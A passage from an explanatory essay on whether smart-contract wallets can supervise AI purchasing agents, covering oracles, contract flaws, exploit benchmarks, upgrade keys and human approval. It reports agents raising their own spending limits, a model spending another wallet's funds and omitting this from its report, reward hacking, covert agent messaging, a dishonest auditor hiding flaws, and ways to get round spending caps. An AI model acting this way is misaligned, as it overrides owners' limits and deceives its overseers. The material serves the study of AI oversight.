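The firm would have similar trouble if it tried to stop its agent from buying a dataset twice. The contract could store a digest of each purchased file (a short code computed from the file's contents) and block payment for any file whose digest was already stored. This would catch accidental repeat purchases, but a dishonest seller could change one character, which produces a completely different digest, and sell the file again.

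Code can check some kinds of work outright. Suppose a contract offers a prize for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 3,233. When someone submits 53 and 61, the contract multiplies them and pays the prize. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, finding them could take years, but checking them would still take an instant.

Few purchases are like this. If the firm commissions a website that must meet technical standards, inform its visitors and look attractive, a program can test the technical standards. To test the rest, somebody would have to define "informative" and "attractive" mathematically, which would cost far more than the website if it could be done at all. Early critics concluded that smart contracts would have few uses until an AI could make such judgments the way a person does.

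AI models can now give a sensible opinion of a website, so that condition is partly met. But a capable model is too large to run on-chain, so its verdict has to come from outside, as an AI judge's does. A contract of a dozen lines could instead collect signed votes from five human reviewers and pay if three approved. Or the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator could each put down a deposit that the contract returned only when all three had signed. This gives the arbitrator a reason to be fair, but lets any one of them block the others' refunds. In all of these arrangements, a person or a model makes the judgment off-chain, and the contract counts signatures.

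### A wrong report, faithfully executed

A smart contract cannot check whether reports about the outside world are true, so a false report has the same effect as a true one. This is called the oracle problem, and crop insurance, Nazarov's favourite use for smart contracts, is subject to it.

Suppose a contract pays a farmer 1,000 USDC if less than 50 millimetres of rain falls in a season. Three weather stations report the total, and the contract takes the middle value. Only 20 millimetres fall, and the crop dies. One station reports 20, but the other two report 200 because they installed the same faulty software update, which multiplies every reading by ten. The middle value is 200, so the contract pays nothing. Every node has run the code correctly and agrees on the result, and the false figure stays on the blockchain permanently. An insurance company that received the same readings could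 still look at a photograph of the field and pay the claim.

Adding more reporters helps against a dishonest minority. Nazarov said that Chainlink's most widely used networks had well over 30 nodes and well over 10 data sources, but that seven nodes and two or three sources might be enough for an early product holding $100,000. An attacker would have to corrupt four of the seven nodes to control a majority, which is profitable if each costs less than $25,000. If there are three sources, the attacker could instead corrupt two of them, and seven honest nodes would pass on the false figure. That is profitable if each source costs less than $50,000. The contract's safety depends on whichever attack is cheaper, and neither calculation covers an accident like the software update.

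The AI agent that the contract supervises may also send it the report. If the firm's wallet released half of each payment only after the agent confirmed delivery, an attacker who took over the agent could confirm deliveries that never happened.

### Getting an honest report

In *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, the economist Joshua Gans (2019) asks why true reports are hard to get even when buyer and seller both know the truth. He argues that a blockchain can make it easier for a buyer to see whether the seller has kept the bargain, but does not make it easier to prove this to an outsider. It also matters who holds the proof. If only the buyer has a document that shows delivery, and producing it would trigger her payment, she will withhold it. Gans therefore finds "human choice in the fine print" of contracts that look automatic, because somebody decides what to report and when. He expects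 sensors to help with some goods but not in general, because people can digitise only so much of the world.

His remedy is to make lying expensive. In his example, a product priced at $15 is worth $30 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The buyer and seller both deposit money in a smart contract, and then the buyer reports the quality.

1. If she reports that the product is good, the seller receives $15.
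2. If she reports that it is bad and the seller accepts this, she sends it back, pays nothing and receives $6 in compensation.
3. If the seller disputes her report, she pays him $6 and then has to choose. She can keep the product for $10. Or she can send it back for the $6 compensation, in which case the seller also pays a $12 fine to a third party.

A buyer who lies about a good product pays $16 for it, $1 more than if she had told the truth. Returning it would be worse, because she would lose a product worth $30. If the product is bad, she will return it, so a seller who disputes her report will only be fined. Both sides therefore do best by telling the truth, and no outsider has to inspect the product.

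The scheme is ingenious but suits the firm's purchases badly. It relies on returns, and a buyer who returns a dataset can keep a copy. If the firm falsely reported that a good dataset was bad and the seller disputed the report, the firm could return the dataset, recover its $6 and still have data worth $30. A seller who expected this would not dispute the report. The scheme also assumes that the buyer can tell good data from bad, and the firm worries that its agent can't. Gans notes that people may avoid a contract in which the other side's mistake could cost them money, although the version of the scheme closest to his did well in a laboratory experiment.

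### Contracts with gaps

Even if every report were honest, the rule would leave things out. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation, and they have long regarded complete contracts as impossible in most practical cases. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't specify what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten. Drafters can't foresee everything and don't want to pay for endless clauses, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter.

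The paper is about the goals people give to AI systems and predates the idea of agent wallets, but its main example also applies to them. A robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path if nobody thought to mention vases. A human worker with the same written terms will walk around the vase because she knows that her contract also has implied terms, which come from courts, custom and her own sense of shame. A smart contract has no implied terms, so one that paid by the box would pay the robot in full even though it knocked over the vase.

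Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the implied terms into the code is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because what people consider acceptable depends so heavily on the situation. For example, nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, though the patients may care a great deal if they hold the vase sacred.

Natalia Levina, a professor of information systems at New York University, reaches a similar conclusion about banana farms in an article for Warwick Business School. Sensors could record the fertiliser, the moisture and the time of harvest, and a contract could pay or penalise the farmer automatically. But the programmer would have to foresee crop disasters, political upheaval and new environmental rules, which would be extremely costly at best. Levina describes a looser arrangement in which sensors collect the data and a person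 decides whether to execute the contract.

People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, intending to renegotiate or let a court decide once more is known. A smart contract can leave such a gap only by giving someone a key and the authority to decide.

Smart contracts are better suited to rules where refusing a request is safe. If a flood closes the firm's data centre, the firm may need 2,000 USDC worth of computing in one day, and the wallet will block the purchase. Nobody had to foresee the flood when writing the rule, because a blocked payment is rarely a disaster and a manager can pay from another account. A contract that controlled a hospital's power supply would be much more dangerous, since blocking the wrong request could kill someone.

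Smart contracts are also better at limiting an agent than at rewarding it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research showing that paying people for what is easy to measure draws their effort away from everything else. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent repairs. One solution is to stop rewarding the measurable part, as schools do when they pay teachers a fixed salary instead of basing pay on students' test scores. A smart contract that pays for results can seldom use this solution, because it can only respond to results that someone can measure.

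A similar case has occurred in AI training. According to Sabin, OpenAI found that an agent assigned to recreate a program had exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. A smart contract that paid for a matching program would have paid that agent too.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

The wallet checks one payment at a time, along with any totals it stores, so an agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that all pass. Suppose the firm forbids its agent to obtain the medical records of named people. The agent buys hospital records from one approved supplier, with the names removed but with each patient's birth date, sex and town. It then buys a directory of residents from another approved supplier that lists the same three details beside each name. Neither purchase contains named medical records, and both are under the cap, but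 the agent can match the shared details to link names to records.

In a town of 20,000 people, 80 years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. If residents are spread evenly across them, about 71% share their combination with nobody else. The agent can therefore name roughly seven in ten of the patients by matching the two files. It does the matching on its own server, where no contract runs. It may do this without any harmful intent, simply because more detail improves its forecasts.

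Contracts can prevent some harms that build up over several transactions. The daily cap stops an agent from spending 600 in small amounts because the wallet keeps a running total. The firm could also have banned buying both files together if someone had foreseen the harm. But 20 approved datasets can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations, and whether any of them is harmful depends on what the agent does with it. Five datasets form only 26 combinations of two or more, which a person could review in a morning, so a short allowlist is more useful than a clever rule about a long one.

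This is harder when there are several agents. If two of the firm's ten agents each buy one of the files, neither wallet has a record of both purchases. A shared contract would record both, but not purchases an agent made from an account it had opened for itself.

### How to test reach and rules

A firm can test what its contract controls by having an agent try to get round it. It could give a capable agent a goal that normally costs money, such as getting a program to run on an outside server, set the spending cap to zero and see whether the agent succeeds anyway. After the events of July, it should use dummy services that it owns. If the agent succeeds with a free account, the contract does not control the agent's access to computers. The Hugging Face break-in has already shown that the contract does not control whether an agent enters other firms' systems. Nazarov's examples of shipping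 and defence will remain unproven until somebody builds the locked crane or launcher they require and skilled attackers, human and AI, fail to get round the lock.

Testing the rule requires cases that people have already judged. The firm's managers could collect 200 purchases that they consider bad, and a programmer could run the proposed code on the data available at the time of each one. Even if the code blocked all 200, it could still miss up to 1.5% of such purchases, at 95% confidence. Past purchases are also too easy a test, because a seller who knows the code will design an offer to pass it. The firm should therefore pay someone to invent purchases that satisfy the code and cheat the firm. That person would probably get around a rule to buy only useful data within an afternoon, but should find little beyond the midnight loophole in a limit of 500 USDC a day, because the limit concerns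 only amounts that the blockchain records.

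## Whether the contract's code can be trusted and corrected

A daily cap is one of the easiest rules to check, but a programmer has to write it as code, and the nodes run that code even if it is wrong. USDC has six decimal places, so its contract records 500 USDC as 500,000,000. Ether has eighteen, and a programmer who used eighteen for USDC out of habit would set the firm's cap at 500 trillion USDC. Ordinary purchases would still go through, so nobody would notice the error until the agent spent more than the intended cap.

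A mistake like this contradicts the second premise of the argument for code, that the contract gives permission only under the stated conditions. Strong signatures don't prevent this, because orders that exploit a faulty check are properly signed.

### The DAO and the Parity wallets

The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. When a member withdrew her share, the contract sent the ether before reducing her recorded balance. A member whose account was itself a contract could therefore withdraw again before the balance changed. On 17 June 2016 somebody used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, worth between $50 million and $60 million. The firm's wallet uses the safer order, raising *spent* before it transfers any money.

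In an open letter that nobody ever authenticated, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that he had only used a feature of the code. This was true in the narrow sense that the code allowed what he did and every node ran it correctly.

The fund's rules kept the attacker from moving the ether for about four weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that moved the fund's ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the network switched to this version, an event known as the fork. A minority kept the old record as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

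The people who run a blockchain's software can override it if enough of them act together, which is some reassurance when an AI is using it. But almost everyone on the network had a reason to care about The DAO, because it held about a seventh of all the ether in existence. Users did not carry out a similar override for the owners of the Parity wallets.

Parity, a software company, made multi-signature wallets for Ethereum. To save on fees, the wallets shared one contract that held most of their code. In July 2017 thieves used a flaw in it to take about 150,000 ether, worth some $30 million, and Parity published a corrected version. The corrected version was also flawed, because nobody had registered as the owner of the shared contract itself. On 6 November 2017 a user did so, apparently by accident, and then called a function that deleted it. This disabled the 587 wallets that relied on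 the code. Their owners still had all their keys but could not move the 513,774 ether in the wallets, worth about $150 million.

A 2018 proposal to restore the deleted code failed to win enough support, and the ether is still stuck in the wallets. Ethereum has since changed its rules so that an existing contract can't be deleted this way. The case is still awkward for supporters of code-based supervision. People now recommend requiring several signatures and including a shutdown function when supervising AI agents, but these wallets had both, and the shutdown function caused the damage.

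### How well AI systems find such flaws

Finding a flaw of this kind used to take a skilled person. In a study that Anthropic published in December, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) measured in dollars how well AI agents can do it. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got the contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack, and had one hour. It succeeded only if it ended with more money than it started with. At least one of the ten models succeeded on 207 of the contracts, or 51%.

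Models may have read about some of those thefts during training, so the team looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts (56%) and took $4.6 million in simulated money. Agents from a year earlier had exploited 2% and taken about $5,000. The dollar figures are a less reliable guide than the success rates because two contracts account for 92% of the value.

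All of these contracts were known to be faulty. In a harder test, two of the models searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw and found two new flaws, worth $3,694. In the first contract, a function meant only to calculate a reward lacked the word that marks it as read-only, so each use credited the caller with extra tokens. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the second contract's developer, and four days later a real attacker found the same flaw and took about $1,000.

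GPT-5's search cost $1.22 a contract, or $1,738 for each flaw it found. That left an average profit of only $109. But a wallet like the firm's holds 10,000 USDC, and if such wallets were faulty as often as these contracts, searching them would pay well. The firm's own agent wouldn't have to search, because it already has the wallet's address and a key to it.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports the newest score on this benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in an updated set, drawn from thefts reported after the training data of every tested model ended. It took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next model. Each model had eight attempts at each contract. With only 12 contracts, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, even if the contracts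 were a random sample. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Still, the result very probably shows a large advance on the 65% that the best model had scored on recent contracts six months before.

A supervisor cares more about finding and repairing a contract's flaws than about exploiting them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a benchmark, built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, that tests AI agents on all three skills using 117 serious flaws from 40 past audits. The best agent exploited 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported lower launch figures for finding flaws (45.6%) and repairing them (41.5%). OpenAI says part of the reason is that draining a contract has a clear end point, whereas agents told to list every flaw sometimes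 stop after the first.

Security specialists soon objected. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled as severe that nobody could exploit in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, pointed out that most of the audits were public before the models' training ended. They tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after every model they used had been released. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed a profitable attack in 110 attempts. Auditors have a business reason to play down AI auditing, and one of the three researchers works at the security firm BlockSec, but bias does not easily explain why all 110 attempts failed.

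*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a third benchmark, uses 541 real thefts and copies of the blockchains where they happened. Its exploitation score is the average share of the original attacker's profit that the agent recovers, and the agent is told in advance which function is faulty.

| Best reported score | Finding flaws | Exploiting them | Repairing them |
|---|---|---|---|
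| EVMbench, February 2026 | 45.6% | 71.0% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 65% | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 in Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The zero in the middle row also comes from models that are older than Mythos Preview and had to do more for themselves. Peng and colleagues made the agents prepare their own tokens, while each agent in Anthropic's benchmark starts with a million.

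Repair was the weakest skill in the June results. A repair counted only if it blocked the original attack and let honest transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs passed both tests, evidently because most of them also blocked honest transactions.

### When the agent is better at finding faults than its owner

According to the argument for code, the owner could swap in a far stronger model without changing the wallet. This is safe only if the wallet has no flaw that the stronger model could find and the weaker one could not, and she may be unable to tell whether it does. The code is public, so the agent can study it without sending the wallet any orders, and the blockchain would record nothing until the agent used what it had learned.

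Xiao and colleagues point out that the contract's owner can use the same skill first, and they released their benchmark partly so that developers could test contracts before publishing them. The owner has an advantage because she can have the code checked before the contract holds any money, and at a dollar or two a scan, she can afford many scans by several models.

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark that "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit". The best detection rate Peng and colleagues measured on EVMbench's flaws was 47.5%. If a scan has that chance of finding each of three flaws in a contract, and the chances are independent, it finds all three about one time in nine.

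Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because the owner can audit only with today's models, while a contract whose code can't change must withstand every later one. A wallet that passed an audit by GPT-5 in August 2025 would have faced, by the following February, a model that scored twice as high at exploitation. It makes sense to audit again whenever a much stronger model comes out, and always before giving such a model the agent's key.

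The auditor might also be dishonest. If the firm asks its purchasing agent's own model to check the wallet, and that model is misaligned, it could leave a flaw out of its report without the report looking wrong. Using a model from a different company makes this less likely. The firm could also plant known flaws in copies of the wallet and check whether the auditor reports them, though a clever auditor might report the planted flaws and omit the real one.

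Peng and colleagues recommend that agents scan first, for breadth, and that human auditors then look for flaws that depend on the contract's purpose. Six of the 22 thefts they studied involved familiar flaws that all or nearly all the agents spotted, so the scan is worth doing. In EVMbench's tests, hints from people raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. For now, people and models together seem to do better than either alone.

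The firm's best protection is probably that its wallet has so little code. The contracts in these benchmarks lend, trade and issue tokens, and many depend on prices and on other contracts. Of the 541 thefts, Huang and colleagues attribute 23% to manipulated prices, which can't affect a wallet that uses no prices. They attribute another 18% to faulty access control and 17% to functions that failed to check their inputs. SafeMoon, a token whose attacker made $8.6 million in March 2023, had an input fault of this kind. Its function for destroying tokens let anyone destroy anyone else's. The wallet could have either an access or an input fault, but these are not hard to look for in thirty lines of code. Short code can still contain a serious error, though. Xiao and colleagues trace the loss of more than $120 million by users of the trading application Balancer in November 2025 to rounding in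 the wrong direction.

### What a proof can establish

Code this short can be checked by formal verification, a stronger method than searching for flaws. Someone writes a specification of exactly what the contract must do, and a program called a prover checks mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, in every possible order. Tests can't cover every case, because an amount on Ethereum can take 2^256 values.

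We can prove that the firm's cap holds, meaning that *spent* never exceeds 500. This is true at the start, when *spent* is 0. Suppose it is true before some order. That order either leaves *spent* unchanged, resets it to 0 for a new day, or raises it to *spent* + *amount*, which the code allows only if the sum is at most 500. So the claim is still true after that order, and therefore after every order. A claim that always stays true in this way is called an invariant.

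Even here the specification needs care. If the owner lowers the cap to 300 on a day when the agent has already spent 450, *spent* exceeds the cap although nothing has gone wrong. The prover would report a failure, so the specification would have to require instead that no payment take the day's total above the cap in force when the agent makes it. A prover can also find a mistake in the design. If the specification limited the agent to 500 in any 24 hours, the prover would reject the code and could produce a counterexample in which the agent spends 500 just before midnight and 500 just after. The proof would succeed despite this loophole if the specification limited spending per calendar day instead.

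Once a contract's code is proved to meet its specification, trusting the contract depends on trusting the specification, which is shorter and easier to read than the code. For The DAO, the rule "no member can withdraw more than her balance" would have been enough to expose the flaw. The Parity flaw would have been harder to catch, because somebody would have had to think to write a rule for the shared contract as well as for the wallets.

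A proof also depends on assumptions about things outside the code. The firm's proof assumes that a transfer of 60 USDC moves 60 USDC, but USDC is itself a contract whose code Circle can replace. It also assumes that the prover and the compiler work properly and that nobody has stolen the owner's key.

Developers can use an invariant without proving it, by having the contract check it at the end of each transaction and cancel any transaction that violates it. This would stop some attacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) examines how much protection this gives, using 359 real attacks on Ethereum between July 2017 and June 2026, and its title suggests a favourable finding. However, the check only catches violations of the invariant the developers wrote, and a wrong invariant can block honest payments.

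### Fixed code or replaceable code

If the audit misses a flaw and the firm finds it a year later, the firm's options depend on a choice it made before the wallet went live.

If a contract's code cannot be changed, a flaw in it is permanent. This is usually the case. Of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, only 153 had replaceable code. Even an agent that could write a perfect repair could not have installed it in the other 388.

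If the code can be replaced, or upgraded, the wallet consists of two contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the money and the address of the second, which holds the rules. An upgrade points the proxy to a contract with different rules, so the nodes could correctly enforce a cap of 500 today and no cap tomorrow. Whoever holds the upgrade key is therefore the real supervisor, because they can change what the agent may spend. This could be a company that rents the wallet to the firm and keeps the key, or the agent itself if it obtains the key.

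This is a real dilemma for a contract with thousands of users, who can't easily agree to move to another one. It is easier for the firm, because its wallet has a single owner. The wallet's code can be made unchangeable while its settings, such as the cap and the list of suppliers, stay changeable. If the code turns out to be wrong, the owner can move the money to a new wallet. This fails if the fault affects the withdrawal function, as it did for the Parity owners, who couldn't get their money out. The arrangement also gives the owner's key a great deal of power, though a thief who stole the key could not disguise a theft of the money as a software update.

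### Softening the choice

Delays, pause functions and multiple signatures make replaceable code less dangerous, each at some cost.

A delay gives people time to object, as The DAO's four weeks did, but it helps only if someone understands the proposed change. An employee can judge at a glance whether a cap should go from 500 to 5,000. If the change is a new contract of 2,000 lines, she may not notice one altered line in two days, and a capable AI would be good at making that line hard to notice. This is another reason to prefer changing numbers to changing code.

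A delay is also a problem when the change is a repair. The repair order is public, so for 48 hours any attacker can see where the unfixed flaw is. The firm should therefore pause the wallet before ordering the repair, and restart it only when the new code is in place. The pause has to cover whatever function is faulty, and the pause function has to work correctly, so it should be the simplest code in the contract.

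Requiring several signatures for an upgrade prevents someone with one stolen key from changing the contract, but it also makes upgrades slower. If five managers hold keys, three must sign, and each has a 60% chance of being reachable within an hour, then the firm has about one chance in three of being unable to act in that hour. That risk is tolerable for an upgrade but not for a pause, so the guard key alone can pause the firm's wallet. However, a pause that anyone can trigger for any reason can itself be used to attack the firm, especially if a competitor can bribe one employee.

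Marino and Juels addressed this problem in a 2016 paper, long before their warning about AI agents. They observed that the ways contract law has developed over centuries to alter and undo agreements often fail when the contract is code. They proposed standards that would let code serve the same purposes, and tried them out on Ethereum. For example, the law distinguishes between ending a contract from now on and rescinding it, which returns both sides to where they began. It also distinguishes between changes that one side has the right to make, changes that need both sides' agreement, and corrections that a court orders because the written terms don't match what the parties meant.

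These distinctions help in deciding who should hold which key. The firm's wallet binds only its own agent, so the owner can reasonably change the cap by right. But if the firm alone could rewrite the terms of the bond that an outside agent posts for a job, it could take the 1,000 USDC whenever it liked, and no sensible seller would put up the money. Changes to those terms should need both signatures, with an arbitrator's key for disputes. Rescission is the hardest to reproduce in code, since a contract can return only what it still holds. Their recent paper describes such "escape hatches" as a gap in the irreversibility that makes AI agents on blockchains dangerous.

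### A legal duty to include a stop function

The European Union requires a stop function in one class of smart contracts, those that carry out agreements to make data available. The requirement is in Article 36 of the Data Act, a regulation on data access and sharing that has applied since 12 September 2025. The article's duties fall on whoever sells an application that uses such a contract or, if there is no seller, on whoever deploys one for others as part of their business. The contract must be robust against errors and manipulation, have access controls, and match the terms of the agreement. There must also be a way to terminate it, and it must contain functions that can reset or stop it, in particular to prevent further accidental transactions.

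The firm buys datasets, so it is a borderline case under Article 36. A payment-only wallet that it wrote for its own use is probably outside the rule. A marketplace that sold an application which released datasets automatically on payment would probably be covered. The article was not written with AI agents in mind. It would not cover a contract for buying computing time, and it would not bind an agent that published its own contract and had no seller behind it.

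In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 of the Data Act as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The article stays in force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the deletion. A separate proposal in the package would amend the AI Act but would not affect Article 36. A seller can check the current text of the Data Act to see whether the article still applies. Deletion would remove the duty to include a stop function, but the firm would still want one.

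## Whether people can still decide and see what happened

Stop functions, time delays and upgrades all depend on someone using a key. The firm's wallet will raise the daily cap from 500 to 5,000 USDC if the order has a valid signature from the owner's key and 48 hours have passed. The nodes check the signature, but they cannot check whether the owner read the order, understood it, or was present when her key signed it.

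### Signing the wrong thing

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Al-Monitor's *North Korea behind $1.5 billion crypto theft, FBI says* (2025) reports that Bybit lost 400,000 ether and calls the theft the largest in cryptocurrency history. According to Benjamin, in *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft*, authorized signers approved the wrong transaction because a false display showed them a different one.

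The theft also shows a weakness in multi-signature wallets. If all the signers rely on the same false display, several signatures protect the money little better than one. A second signature protects it much better if the second manager checks the order on different equipment or phones a colleague to ask what the payment is for.

### Approvals the owner never gave

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of Circle's commercial agent wallet. Nine of ten models raised their own spending limit at least once, although the change was supposed to need the owner's approval. Circle's own service administered the limits as a policy, so the agents did not defeat a smart contract. But the firm's wallet could fail the same way if the agent could reach whatever the owner signs with. COINTURK's *Yale ve Cornell, AI ajanların cüzdan limitlerini izinsiz artırdığını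 buldu* reports that the researchers expect similar risks in wallets from Coinbase and MetaMask but have not demonstrated them.

Circle replied that its documentation tells owners to give approvals themselves and to keep the means of approval away from the agent, according to 24-ore's *Agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale i rritën vetë limitet e shpenzimeve kripto*, relaying a CoinDesk report. Circle added this warning after the researchers disclosed their results in September. Breckenridge and colleagues call the warning sensible but object that the service should enforce the separation instead of relying on owners to maintain it.

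The paper's remedy is to bind each approval to a separate device that the agent does not control. It proves that if the agent has taken over the owner's computer, no approval scheme can be secure without something like this. In its model, everything the owner sees and sends passes through that computer, so the agent can work out what she would send if she approved and send it itself.

A separate device is necessary but not always enough. It also needs a protected link to the owner, so that it can either show her something the agent can't read or receive something from her that the agent can't forge, and a similar link to the service that enforces the limit. A security key with a button and no screen doesn't provide the necessary link to the owner, because a press shows only "that the human agreed, not to which message". Its owner could make the same mistake as Bybit's signers. The researchers'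 prototype, Countersign, is a phone app that displays the exact change and signs it only after a fingerprint or face check. It still depends on the phone's operating system being secure.

The stronger version of their scheme also prevents an owner from handing her power of approval to the agent, so a manager could not approve a payment and later claim that the agent had done it. This matters if an employer or regulator wants to hold somebody responsible. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes such responsibility as one purpose of having a person involved, since someone who will bear the consequences of mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The manager could still approve a payment without reading it, a problem that Breckenridge and colleagues leave out of scope.

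### Too many requests

Suppose the firm's agent makes 200 payments a day and a manager has to approve each one. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take an hour and 40 minutes. At five seconds each, they take 17 minutes, but she has time to read little more than a name and an amount. Nearly every request is fine, so she gets into the habit of approving them.

People are also more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. If one in a thousand of the firm's payments is bad, the manager is looking for an even rarer target, and a dishonest seller will have tried to make it look ordinary.

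a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* goes further and claims that putting a human in the loop is fast becoming physically impossible, because agents already act faster than people can check them. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, so it has an interest in automated alternatives. The claim is plausible for the approval of every payment but not for a few important decisions. If the firm's wallet needs a signature only for new suppliers, large payments and changes to the limits, the manager may get three requests a week. She can read those properly. If she doesn't answer, the wallet should refuse.

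*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a more flexible arrangement called dynamic authorisation, in which authority shifts between people and the AI as conditions change. A smart contract can do a crude version of this by requiring a signature whenever the agent pays a supplier added in the past week. A subtler version would need a model to flag unusual payments. That model would determine which payments the manager reviews, and she would rarely learn about the ones it wrongly let through.

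*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the oversight provisions of the European Union's AI Act are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

### Letting token holders vote

Some contracts give the owner's powers to the holders of the project's tokens, who vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. The contract carries out the result. This prevents a thief with a single stolen key from loosening the limits, but it also leaves decisions to whichever token holders choose to vote.

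A July 2024 vote at Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, shows how few tokens may be needed to pass a plan. Token holders voted 682,191 to 633,636 to move 499,000 of the service's COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product run by the plan's supporters. The total supply is 10 million COMP, so holders used about 13% of all tokens to vote, and less than 7% were enough to win. A single large holder led the winning side. Opponents called the vote an attack, and the supporters dropped the plan within days, after negotiations.

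In general, if a fraction *t* of the tokens votes, slightly more than *t*/2 of all tokens is enough to win. A minimum turnout requirement makes it harder for a small group to take control, but it can also prevent holders from tightening a limit quickly. The blockchain does not check whether a voter is a person, so an agent with enough money could buy tokens and vote to raise its own cap.

a16z crypto suggests that people could each have an AI delegate to read proposals and vote as they would wish. This could raise turnout considerably. But if most of the delegates ran on the same company's model, an update to that model could change the result of a vote without any holder changing her mind. The article makes a similar point about the agents that holders supervise. Holders may vote on a policy, but their authority is "pretty thin" if one provider can alter the AI that carries it out. If they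 vote to remove a supplier from an allowlist, the contract can enforce the decision. If they vote that the agent should favour careful suppliers, they depend on the model.

### What the public record contains

To decide well, people also need to know what the agent has done. The blockchain's permanent record helps, but it lacks much of what a reviewer would want to know.

| On the record | Not on the record |
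|---|---|
| The account that sent the order | The person or software that used the account |
| The recipient and the amount | What the payer received in return |
| The time of the block | When the agent decided to pay, and why |
| The contract and function called, with the data supplied | The instruction the agent was following |
| Whether the order succeeded or failed | Orders refused before they reached the blockchain, and everything done off-chain |

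After the AIxbt theft, the agent posted that it had lost 30 ether, but anyone could see on the blockchain that about 55.5 had gone. The cause was harder to establish. Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent first claimed someone had "baited" it into paying, while a member of its team denied this and blamed unauthorised access to a dashboard. The payment would look the same on the blockchain in either case.

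Even payment totals can mislead, because they can include artificial activity such as people trading with themselves. After removing such activity, a16z crypto estimates that agents make about $1.6 million of payments a month through x402, compared with a reported figure of $24 million. Money may have moved in every payment, but a reader still has to decide which payments reflect meaningful activity.

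Investigators can learn a lot from the blockchain's record when they know where to start. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published dozens of Ethereum addresses linked to the thieves and asked exchanges and other services to block money that came from them. By then the thieves had spread some of the assets over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The addresses do not carry names, so investigators had to make the link to North Korea themselves. The lack of names is one reason Marino and Juels count pseudonymity among the dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency.

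Outsiders can also read a public record without waiting for a company to release it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI told the public weeks after it learned that its agents had used the site as a message board. If an agent misuses a blockchain account, outsiders can see the transactions at once, but they still have to know that the account is the agent's and that it is doing something wrong.

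### A transaction that looked ordinary

An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for people to decide what an AI system does and to see what it did. On 26 June 2026, during training, an internal model had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and publish smart contracts on Sepolia, a test network where ether has no market value. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from accounts it found. The model found an account whose key it could use and paid the network's fees from it. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model then described the task as complete without mentioning whose funds it had used.

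The transaction was public from the start, but it had a valid signature and showed only an account paying to publish contracts, which is what people use Sepolia for. The evidence that the model had acted without permission was off-chain, in its instructions and in a log of its reasoning. In that log, the model considered whether it was allowed to use the funds and decided it was acceptable, partly because they had no real value.

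OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, after expanding its internal monitoring, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. Nobody has publicly identified the account's owner.

The public record could still have helped a reviewer who compared it with the task. The contracts were published on Sepolia, which requires a fee, and OpenAI had given the model no money. A reviewer who asked which account had paid the fee would have found the problem in minutes. But she would have needed to know what the model was allowed to do, and to doubt its report that all had gone well.

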